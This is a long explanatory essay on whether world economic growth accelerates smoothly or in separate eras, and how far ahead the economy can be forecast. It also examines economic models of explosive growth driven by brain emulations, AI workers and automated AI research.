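Roodman's theoretical argument is stronger than his date. Standard growth theory gets steady growth by assuming that something, usually population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman lets output feed back into every input, so that a richer world has more people, more machines and more research. With plausible parameter values, growth in that model almost always dies away or accelerates rather than settling at a constant positive rate. This is true even when new ideas get harder to find, as long as all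 the inputs together bring increasing returns. On this view, the puzzle is why American income per person has grown steadily, at roughly 1.7% a year, for two centuries, particularly as the country's population growth fell by three-quarters over the same period.

### Did growth accelerate before industry?

Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2020 that the pre-industrial data do not show steady acceleration. He argued that Kremer's regressions show only that population grew faster late in the record than early in it, which would also be true if growth had made two sudden jumps. Telling a smooth curve from two jumps requires looking at the long period before industry. Garfinkel fitted the equation to population figures ending in 1700 and estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes 1 and includes 0, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

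A rough calculation with the McEvedy and Jones figures supports him. Population rose from about 5 million in 5000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1, doubling roughly every 980 years. From then until 1500 it doubled about every 1,130 years. Growth in the second period should have been about fourteen times as fast as in the first if B were 1, and about four times as fast if B were 0.55, but it was slightly slower. The figures are poor, and the second period includes the Black Death, but only very bad luck or very bad data could hide a fourfold speed-up for fifteen centuries.

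Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who favours the accelerating curve, answered Garfinkel by comparing growth over a longer period. Output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the 10,000 years before that, it would have risen 13,000-fold, and nobody thinks it did. In De Long's unadjusted series, it rose about fiftyfold over those 10,000 years.

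So growth must have sped up at some point. But this is weaker evidence for a smooth curve than it seems, because Christiano starts so early that the comparison includes the arrival of farming, where Hanson's model also has a jump. The result is also very sensitive to a poor estimate of how much output grew between the year 1 and 1700. If output only doubled, the same calculation gives a rise of about sixtyfold over the earlier period, which is close to De Long's figure without any acceleration.

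Garfinkel also looked for evidence outside the usual population series. Archaeologists can use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each century as a rough guide to a region's population. Such studies seem to show separate surges in different parts of the world, each following the start of intensive farming there. Christiano wondered whether researchers had dated the start of intensive farming independently or had simply placed it where the population began to rise. Garfinkel wasn't sure, and thought there was perhaps a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data could not help decide the question.

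The evidence from the centuries just before industrialization is also inconclusive. World population grew quickly after 1500. This could be the start of a smooth acceleration, or it could reflect the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which was a large, one-off addition to the food supply.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong question. He argued that whether B equals 1 matters for judging Kremer's paper, but that the important question for the future is whether B is above 0, because any positive value makes growth accelerate to infinity. The mathematics is right. However, Garfinkel's range also includes 0, so the pre-industrial evidence does not show that B is positive.

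Roodman also criticized Hanson's method. He pointed out that a curve plus an unspecified error will fit anything, including the Manhattan skyline. Comparing two models requires specifying what kind of errors each allows, then checking whether the actual errors match, which Kremer did but Hanson did not. Roodman's own model has a problem by this standard because its errors come in runs, with output persistently above its predictions during the nineteenth century and persistently below them after 1960. He accepts that growth may really have sped up in episodes, but he has not seen a simple set of equations that would produce them.

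### Which reading forecasts better

Supporters of the accelerating curve, including Christiano, suggest a harder test than Hanson's on the twentieth century. Someone would refit both models at hundred-year intervals through history, use each to assign probabilities to outcomes over the next hundred years, and add up the scores. They expect Hanson's CES model to lose because its eight adjustable parameters, compared with four in Roodman's, let it fit past accidents that don't help predict the future. Christiano also suspects that many random histories generated by Roodman's model would look about as step-like as the real one.

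Defenders of separate eras can accept this and still object that the contest rewards the wrong skill. A model could score well by being roughly right in ordinary centuries, yet miss the rare break entirely. They would rather ask whether output is about to grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling took. But the answer has been yes only once or twice in history, so almost any model can be tuned to get it right.

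The nearest thing to a result is a test Roodman ran on his own model. For each date, he refitted the model to earlier data only and checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. Before about 1500, there were often too few observations to fit the model. After that, growth exceeded the predictions during the first century of the industrial revolution and has fallen short of them since 1960. The first miss wasn't enormous, since the model fitted to data up to 1700 gives roughly a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. Still, we would expect a smooth curve to fail this way if the world had gone through a sudden step.

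Hanson's CES fit also overestimates recent growth, so the second miss is not evidence in its favor. Both models predict that growth would keep accelerating, but it drifted down for half a century.

Christiano makes a more modest argument that does not depend on which model is right. In 2017 he listed how long each doubling of world product had taken since the year 1, using De Long's unadjusted series. The first took about 1,000 years and the next 600, followed by 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. Rapid acceleration is very rare when history is measured in years, but the periods of acceleration around farming and industry make up about half of history when it is measured in doublings. So growth has a fair chance of speeding up again in any one doubling. He expected the economy to be doubling every few years at some point in the following 20 to 80 years.

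The best objection to Christiano's reading comes from the latest entries in his own list. World growth was around 6% a year in the mid-1960s and is now, about three doublings later, little more than half that. If doublings are the right way to measure time, this is a long slowdown, and the fastest growth may already be in the past. Christiano accepts that history alone can't support a firm forecast, but he thinks it undermines the common assumption that the next century will resemble the last few decades.

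### How much warning there would be

If growth rises with the size of the economy, it should speed up visibly for decades before it becomes very fast. The table starts from today's 3.2% growth rate and applies the equation with B at 0.55 and no random shocks.

| Doublings from now | Year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2026 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 2044 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2056 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2065 | 10% |
| 4 | 2070 | 15% |
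| 5 | 2074 | 21% |
| 6 | 2077 | 31% |

*An accelerating path from today's growth rate.*

Economists often call growth explosive once it reaches 30% a year. On this path, that happens about twenty years after growth passes 7%, a rate the world economy has never sustained. In Hanson's illustration of a new era, growth rises from 6% to 50% in four years.

A new era could arrive with even less warning than that. Suppose a new kind of production makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every month while the rest stays the same size. In the first month it adds only 0.1% to world output, too little to notice. Ten months later it is half of the economy. People might see it coming by watching that one industry, if they knew which one to watch, but they could learn almost nothing from the world growth rate until the last few months.

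If growth is one long acceleration, today's unremarkable rates mean that explosive growth is probably still decades away, because the intermediate rates have yet to appear. If history instead comes in eras, growth would look just as steady a year before the next transition as a century before.

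## How far ahead can be foreseen, measured in doublings

Hanson thought people can see through a certain number of doublings of the economy, however long those doublings take, according to the transcript in Fox Business' *Why Our Crystal Balls Are Shrinking* (2016). On this view, people could see a few thousand years ahead when the economy doubled every thousand years, and can see a few decades ahead now that it doubles every 15 years or so. Hanson was disagreeing with David Gardner, a co-founder of the investment company The Motley Fool, who had told him on a podcast in September 2016 that the future seemed to be getting harder to predict. Gardner said that an ancient Egyptian could say pretty well what his grandchildren would be doing, but that he himself could see only a few years ahead.

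The prediction horizon is the distance ahead beyond which forecasts do no better than ignorance. On Hanson's view this distance stays roughly constant in doublings, so it shrinks in years as growth speeds up. Combined with his account of growth modes, the claim leads to an argument that nobody can see far past a transition:

- The way people live and work changes with the size of the economy, not with the calendar.
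- People can foresee the results of a few doublings, but not of many.
- A transition packs many doublings into a short time.
- A transition also changes the relationships that forecasters rely on, so old trends mislead them.

### A horizon of three doublings

Hanson didn't say how many doublings make "a few". The table assumes three.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|
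| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 670,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 2,700 years |
| Industry, using Hanson's round figure | 15 years | 45 years |
| Industry, at today's growth rate | 22 years | 66 years |
| A possible next era | 1 month | 3 months |

*The prediction horizon in each era, if it is always three doublings.*

The 670,000-year figure means that someone who knew how foragers lived at one date could have described fairly well how their descendants lived hundreds of thousands of years later. This is doubtful, since *Homo sapiens* appeared during the last 670,000 years before farming.

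Now suppose the economy goes on doubling every 22 years until the start of 2060, then begins to double every month. Between the start of 2026 and the start of 2061 it doubles

34 / 22 + 12 ≈ 13.5 times

Without the transition, output would double 35 / 22 ≈ 1.6 times, or roughly triple. It would grow about 12,000-fold if the transition happens.

With steady growth, a three-doubling horizon reaches 2092. With the transition, the economy doubles only one and a half times by the start of 2060 but completes its third doubling in mid-February of that year. A three-doubling horizon measured from the last day of 2059 would be three months away, although anyone extrapolating from recent growth would put it 66 years away.

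Such an abrupt switch exaggerates the effect, but a more gradual one still produces it. In Hanson's illustration of a gradual transition, the economy doubles 4.7 times in the four years when growth climbs from 14% to 500%. If those years began in 2060, the horizon would fall in mid-2062, compared with 2065, when the third doubling ends on the smoothly accelerating path.

A farmer in 1500 faced the same problem. At the farming rate, the economy would have taken until about 4200 to double three times, but in De Long's unadjusted series it had done so by about 1890.

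Even a perfect forecast of output would have misled a forecaster about other things, such as population. World income in 1500 was about $513 per person. Suppose he had known that output would reach $2,052 billion in 1900, and had assumed, following Malthus, that extra output would support more people rather than raise income per person. He would have expected a population of four billion. The actual population was 1.6 billion, because income per person had more than doubled. The link between output and population had held for thousands of years, but it broke during the period he was trying to predict.

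### Whether change keeps pace with growth

Gardner's Egyptian could have predicted his grandchildren's work. A farmer on the Nile in 530 BCE had good reason to think his grandchildren would farm there too. But the Persians conquered Egypt in 525 BCE, Alexander the Great took it in 332 BCE, Rome in 30 BCE and Arab armies around 640 CE. By then most Egyptians had given up their old gods for Christianity. All of this happened in less than one and a half doublings of the farming economy. Slow growth made tools and occupations predictable, but rulers and religions could still change within a few years.

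Among modern countries too, those with more erratic incomes have tended to grow more slowly. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses data on income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to measure how far each country tends to drift from the world trend over 50 years. Australia typically drifts by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, and Liberia by a factor of about 3.8. Civil war and bad government can cause both erratic incomes and slow growth.

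The timing of some events doesn't depend on economic growth. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead, and people grow old at the same speed in a fast-growing economy as in a slow one. How far ahead we can predict therefore depends on what we are predicting. Hanson's claim is most plausible for technology, work and the ways of life that depend on them, and it has little bearing on wars or religions.

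### The record of long-range forecasts

At recent growth rates, the economy doubles one to three times in 20 to 50 years. If people can foresee events a few doublings ahead, forecasts made 20 to 50 years in advance should have been fairly accurate. Researchers have checked several collections of such forecasts.

In a 2013 study reviewed in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), 38 to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead came true, but only 14% of longer ones did. A forecast counted as correct if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span. The longer forecasts did much worse even though this rule allowed them larger errors, such as six years for a 20-year forecast compared with eighteen months for a five-year one.

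A better-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. The successes included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst failures included human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) points out that Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of such predictions, so they seem to have been hugely overconfident.

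Their forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in other fields were less than 50% correct. This counts against the idea that rapid change is hard to foresee. World output roughly doubled twice between 1967 and 2000, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some sixteen times.

Perhaps computing was easy to predict because it improved so steadily. But the forecasts may also have done well because nearly all of them were that some invention would exist by 2000, and optimists do well at such forecasts in any field that happens to advance quickly. A fairer test would have included forecasts about what people would do with the computers.

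Kott and Perconti's own results are more encouraging. They collected 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology for 2020 from works published between 1990 and 2000, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. They describe the overall accuracy as quite high. But the standard was generous, because a technology counted if any advanced country had a fully tested prototype, even if no army used it. One of the five sources was also a thriller by an army intelligence officer, and nobody knows how many less accurate thrillers could have been chosen instead.

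The review also includes a small study of forecasts made in 1981, when researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

The most careful test concerns politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. After the last deadline had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

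A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), reports how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that did not. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
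|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession, specialists and others | 0.86 | 0.75 |

*How well forecasters separated what happened from what did not.*

Looking 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average probabilities of 71 to 75%, and all three went on to test weapons. They gave Taiwan 1%. They did worst on Iran, at 52%. They spent about a minute on each country.

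Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into these impressive scores. They chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute the results to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A specialist can check for the particular materials, money and motives that building a bomb requires, but borders move for many unrelated reasons, and specialists on borders did no better than anyone else.

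Most other forecasts were recorded too badly for us to learn much from them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence to guide a grant-maker and concluded that he had learned little of value. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters said how confident they were. Hardly any studies compare the forecasts with a simple method such as extending a trend, which matters because some successes were easy. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was within a few per cent of the truth, but it was an easy one to make because population had been growing steadily for decades. Muehlhauser also commissioned Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to check at least 400 forecasts, but he found its results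 hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

Hanson gives his own list of successful forecasts in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy of brain emulations. The blogger Scott Alexander objects in *Book Review* (2016) that nearly all of those forecasts looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most predicted a single number, such as a population or a price, rather than a whole society.

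The exception is an article from 1900 in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Watkins foresaw telephone calls to anywhere in the world and cameras that send pictures over the same distances. He also expected strawberries as large as apples, the disappearance of all insects, and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions at least somewhat correct.

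World output grew nearly nineteenfold in the twentieth century, so Watkins was forecasting across a little over four doublings. His record fits a horizon of a few doublings reasonably well, and it fits a horizon of 50 years just as well. The same is true of the other forecasts considered here, because they all come from a single era in which doublings took roughly 15 to 40 years. Testing whether foresight depends on doublings or on years would require scored forecasts from an era with a very different growth rate, and there are none from the farming era.

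### Uncertainty within an era and about the era

Economists who forecast growth many decades ahead usually give a range, which is well calibrated if the outcome falls inside it as often as they say it will. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical models on 136 historical series, covering ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They found that the ranges could be well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, but not 50.

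Müller and colleagues go further and forecast income per person a century ahead. In their model, each country's income follows a shared world trend plus its own slow-moving deviation, and the trend's growth rate can drift. Their central forecast is that income per person worldwide will grow by 2.0% a year, with a 67% chance that the average will be between 1.1% and 3.0%. Over a hundred years, income would grow about threefold at the low end of that range and about twentyfold at the high end.

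Even this wide range depends partly on judgment, because 118 years of data contain very little information about how much the growth rate drifts over time. The economists had to choose a plausible value in advance, and the data barely changed it. When they used only data up to 1977 to forecast the following decades, about half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted ranges. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better.

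The model's data all come from the industrial era, so it describes uncertainty within that era and leaves out the chance that the era will end. A single year of monthly doubling would add 8.3 percentage points to average annual output growth over the century, while the top of the 67% range is only one point above the centre.

One can combine the two kinds of uncertainty by hand. If p is the chance of a transition before the forecast date, the probability of any outcome A is

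P(A) = (1 − p) · P(A without a transition) + p · P(A with a transition)

Suppose, for illustration, that a transition has a 1% chance of starting in any given year. The chance of a century without one is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Suppose also that a transition would always push income per person outside the 67% range, either far above it or, if the number of workers grew as fast as output, well below it. The chance that income stays inside the range is then 0.37 × 0.67, or about 25%, even if the range was an excellent forecast for the industrial economy.

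It is very hard to say what p should be, and a good forecasting record in ordinary times doesn't settle the matter. In 1997 Tetlock's group also asked forecasters for the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years. The proliferation specialists put it at 11% on average, and the other forecasters at 18%. There was no war, so the specialists got better scores, but they would have got worse scores than the others if there had been one. A transition is a similar event, because people who confidently expect the present era to continue will look like the best forecasters until it ends.

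Debate hasn't produced agreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists chosen for their skill at prediction, to discuss threats to humanity's survival. After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society come less from technical disagreements than from different assumptions about how technology develops and how far ahead it makes sense to look. They mention the historian Henry Adams as an early case of extrapolation going wrong. He extended the doubling pattern of coal output to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The world economy grew by only a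 few per cent in 2025.

### Predictions that begin with "if"

Hanson told Gardner that it is hard to guess which technologies will arrive and when, but that one can say a lot about what would follow if a particular one did. This is a conditional prediction, a forecast of what would follow from a given technology or event, not of whether or when it will happen.

Such a prediction might work beyond the horizon because it doesn't have to trace every doubling in between. Suppose someone in 1700 had asked what would happen if carrying a tonne of grain 100 miles became twenty times cheaper. Economic theory predicts, without giving dates, that grain prices in different towns would move closer together, towns could grow larger than the surrounding farmland could feed, and farmers on poor soil near a city would lose business. Railways later had these effects. *The Age of Em* applies the same method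 on a much larger scale, using ordinary economics, physics and psychology to work out how a society of brain emulations would operate.

Hanson is fairly modest about his results. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall. If the analysis is useless when those assumptions fail, these figures imply that the assumptions have roughly a one in three chance of holding.

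Gardner recalled a much lower number, about one in a thousand, and Hanson replied that the chance of everything in the book being right is ridiculously low. The two statements are compatible. If a book makes 20 independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.08%, yet a reader can expect 14 to be right.

Climate science offers an example of how to judge conditional predictions. A climate model predicts how much the planet will warm if people emit a given amount of carbon dioxide. The modellers may be right about the physics but wrong about how much people will emit. One reader's comment on RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) criticizes a sceptic for comparing projected and actual warming without correcting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. The fair test is to run the old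 model with the actual emissions and compare its result with the observed warming.

Economists can't yet do the same for a new growth era, because the condition has to come true first. Past transitions suggest how the method might fail. A forecaster in 1700 who correctly assumed steam power and cheap coal would probably still have used Malthus's rule and predicted far too large a population. Theories are most useful here if they held both before and after earlier transitions. Supply and demand did, but the link between income and family size did not.

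Alexander objects more specifically to Hanson's frequent argument that competition will be fiercer in the future, so people will adopt whatever arrangement is most efficient. Watkins used the same reasoning to predict that English would drop three letters from its alphabet because it could manage without them. Inefficient customs can last for centuries if everybody is used to them and nobody gains by changing first. Alexander also thinks that the amount of detail in the book, including two pages on future swear words, suggests more confidence than Hanson claims to have.

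Conditional forecasts tend to lose their value when they go into detail. Tetlock and colleagues discuss John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1919 that the peace terms imposed on Germany would breed resentment and a desire for revenge. The Second World War depended on the rise of the Nazi Party and on other governments giving way to it for so long. Nobody in 1919 could have predicted either development, though Keynes's admirers credit him with foreseeing the war.

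### How long growth can last

People may also know some physical limits on the far future. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates how long the world economy could keep growing by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have doubled some 234 times and be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling much faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

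The conclusion barely depends on the number of atoms. The solar system has about 10^57 atoms, so the economy could double 189 times before there was one present-day world economy per atom. The galaxy has about ten trillion times as many, which would allow only 43 more doublings.

Faster growth reaches the limit sooner. At today's growth rate of 3.2% a year, 234 doublings would take about 5,100 years. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20.

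Hanson made the same kind of argument earlier, in *Limits to growth* (2009). If output doubled every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses his calculation to support its view that growth will eventually be close to zero.

No law of physics strictly forbids an economy of this size, because output measures value rather than matter. A song or a medical discovery can be worth a great deal and use almost no atoms. But Hanson doubts that living in ever better virtual worlds could raise living standards by anything like the required amount. He also expects useful discoveries to run out, because people will eventually have learned nearly everything worth knowing.

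The reply does show that the atom count is not a proof. But an economy that grew at 2% a year for ten thousand years would become about 10^86 times more valuable, and someone who believes that is possible needs to explain what people would be buying.

Wages have risen because output has grown faster than people could raise and train new workers. Hanson argues that incomes must eventually fall once growth drops below the rate at which population could grow. His colleague Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2009), found this pessimism strange because Hanson had also speculated that the economy might soon double every few days. But the two ideas are consistent, since growth that fast would use up the possible doublings within a few years.

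The fall in incomes is less certain than the end of growth. Incomes would fall only if people had as many children as they could support, but births per woman have halved since the 1950s even though incomes rose. Hanson could reply that, over enough generations, people who want large families will leave more descendants than people who don't. That would take a long time, and governments or customs might prevent it.

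Karnofsky sees three ways for the present kind of growth to end: it could fade away, speed up until it hits the limits, or stop in a catastrophe. The physical argument doesn't favour any of them and gives little indication of when growth of this kind will end. If the end were equally likely to come in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it coming in the next one would be about 1.2%. Expecting it sooner requires evidence about particular technologies or dangers.

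## What could start a faster era: brain emulations and AI

Hanson ruled out most technologies as the cause of a new growth era because they affect too little of the economy. He argued in the IEEE Spectrum article that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small part of output in rich countries. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing equipment, which in 2008 made up less than a tenth of American output. But wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace workers would affect nearly the whole economy at once.

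Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that to produce very fast growth, a technology must raise the return on the worst investment that anyone still makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Nearly free electricity generation would not be enough, because most of what customers pay covers delivery. A few very profitable new projects would not be enough either, because investors would use up the extra profit racing to start them first. Hanson thought no technology so far had met this requirement. Machines that can do most jobs might meet it, since every kind of investment uses labour.

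### When output can buy workers

A firm with more orders can install more machines within months, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. A standard production formula shows why this matters:

Y = A · L^α · K^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers and K is capital, such as buildings and machines. If α is 0.7, 10% more workers raise output by about 7%. With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so growth slows toward zero.

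Now suppose firms can buy a computer that does everything a worker does, at a price c. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and spends a fraction f of those savings on computer workers:

dL/dt = s · f · Y / c

dK/dt = s · (1 − f) · Y

Labour has become accumulable, meaning that people can increase the amount of it by investing output. Doubling L and K together doubles output, which pays for twice as many new workers and machines. If nothing wears out, growth settles at

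g = A · s · (f/c)^α · (1 − f)^(1−α)

and continues at that rate even if nobody invents anything.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put American figures into this model and found that growth would exceed 30% a year if a computer worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They estimated that the hardware and electricity to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that cost, saving 20% of output would be just enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

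The 30% growth estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost of $15,000 per worker. In the formula, growth is proportional to c^(−0.7), where c is the cost of a worker, so a tenfold higher cost would cut growth from 30% to 6%. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times the one used to get $15,000. If each worker also needed a $100,000 robot, roughly the price of an industrial spot-welding robot in 2015, growth would be about 7%. But Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which would cut the computing cost of each worker by a factor of 16 in a decade.

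The formula also assumes that extra workers can make up for missing equipment. At 30% growth, with savings divided to maximize growth, ordinary capital would be worth only about ten weeks of output, compared with about three years' worth in the United States today. Estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu quote for the American economy suggest that labour and capital replace each other less easily than the formula assumes. A shortage of power stations or factories would therefore slow growth more than the formula implies.

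If machines can also do research, growth may keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that 1% more research input eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.32%. If 1% more of everything investment can buy directly raises output by β%, the total increase in output is (β + 0.32)%. When this total exceeds 1%, each round of investment makes a larger one possible, and growth is hyperbolic. Today β is only about 0.3, because investment can buy capital but not workers. Once it can buy both, β should be close to 1, above the 0.68 needed for hyperbolic growth.

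The same calculation helps explain a result in Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic literature, revised in September 2025. They found that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it on its own. Machines that invent things add less to growth while people still have to do all the other work.

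### Hanson's machine-intelligence model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, separates computers from other capital because their price has fallen so much faster:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

M is ordinary computers, which help workers, and L now includes people and machines that can replace them. Machine workers are too expensive at first, so firms buy none. Once computer prices fall far enough, a machine worker earns as much as an ordinary computer of the same price, and firms begin to buy both.

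If computer prices fall at a steady rate p, the economy grows at

(g_A + α · g_H + γ · p) / (1 − β − γ) before machine workers

(g_A + (α + γ) · p) / (1 − α − β − γ) after them

where g_A is the growth of general technology and g_H the growth of the human population. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Growth rises from 4.3% to 45%, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

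Changing how fast computer prices fall makes an enormous difference.

| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Hanson's assumption) | 4.3% | 45% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 21% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Prices stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

*Growth in Hanson's model at different rates of progress in computing.*

In this model, replaceable labour would do little for growth if computers stopped getting cheaper. This differs from Erdil and Besiroglu's result because Hanson's three shares add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He chose low shares to keep the estimate conservative. Raising each share by a fifth, while keeping growth before the change the same, cuts the new doubling time to under six months.

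A version in which technology improves with practice is far more sensitive to the human share of production. Reducing that share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 no steady growth rate exists, and growth accelerates without limit. Because such small changes have such large effects, the model is a poor guide to how fast growth would become, although growth speeds up in every version.

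Wages fall in the basic model because people compete with machines that keep getting cheaper. Suppose a machine worker costs $10,000, interest is 10% a year and the machine loses 29% of its value each year, halving every two years. Its owner needs to earn about $3,900 from it in the first year, so a person doing the same job cannot charge more than that. Two years later the machine costs half as much, and the wage has halved too. But some customers may insist on being served by people. If that leaves people with a labour share of 0.05, their wages rise with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

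In practice, machines take over jobs gradually. Hanson pictures tasks as a landscape with water rising over it, where machines do the tasks under water and people do the ones on dry land. Each task machines take over makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, which has so far raised most people's wages. But if much of the land is at nearly the same height, a small further rise floods a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson expects this to happen with brain emulations, which would be about as good as people at almost everything people do.

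### The emulation economy

An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular scanned human brain. It behaves as that brain would, and people can copy it and speed it up. Making one requires very detailed scans, powerful computers and an accurate model of each type of brain cell. In 2008 Hanson expected the scans and computers within a few decades and thought the cell models might take longer. The largest simulation he mentioned had 8 million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

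Hanson guessed that the first brain emulation, or em, might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An employer who wanted a thousand engineers could train one em and copy it, so education would cost almost nothing per worker. He expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand people who are unusually good at em jobs.

Copying also lowers wages. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by running another copy. These copies compete for work until pay barely covers their hardware, energy, cooling and space. The economy's total output could still be enormous, because there might be billions or trillions of ems.

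Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month, mostly through growth in the number of ems rather than new inventions. A typical em would think roughly a thousand times as fast as a person, so a month would feel like 83 years to it. The economy would therefore seem to grow more slowly to ems than ours does to us. This era might last only a year or two of calendar time, or 12 to 24 doublings, before something stranger replaced it.

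The monthly doubling is close to what Hanson gets by extrapolating past growth eras, but growth in his machine-intelligence model is much slower. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler model, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could double monthly only if a computer worker cost about $130. Its ordinary capital, meaning buildings and equipment, would be worth less than three days of output, or about two weeks' output if the economy saved everything. Factories would have to earn back their cost almost as soon as they opened. Perhaps ems could build that quickly, but the historical growth record gives no evidence about construction times.

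The full picture also depends on several assumptions:

- Emulation becomes possible within roughly a century.
- It arrives before any other kind of AI can do most human jobs.
- Governments do not prevent people from copying ems and putting them to work.
- Present-day economics and psychology still apply to a society of copied minds.

Each of these guesses might be reasonable, but all of them have to hold, as do hundreds of more detailed ones. Hanson told Gardner that the chance of the whole book being right was ridiculously low.

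The second assumption has held up least well. In 2008 Hanson thought that copying the brain offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and are on track to do most AI research within a few years. Although these systems are not emulations, the general argument about growth still applies, because it only requires workers that firms can buy. But much of what Hanson inferred about ems from human psychology may not apply to today's AI systems.

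### Automating AI research

AI that does AI research can increase the supply of researchers without more computers. If a new method halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same data centre can run twice as many to look for the next improvement. Whether this process speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If doubling the number of researchers eventually makes the software more than twice as efficient, each round is larger than the last. At the economy-wide figure of 0.32, the process would fade quickly, but software may be much easier to improve than the economy as a whole.

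Other feedback loops can help, since AI could design better chips and the extra output from AI could pay for more chip factories. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research group Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, and none of the loops has yet run without people.

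In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the loops in one model. Discoveries in one research field help other fields, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, where machines do all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, output goes to infinity within six years.

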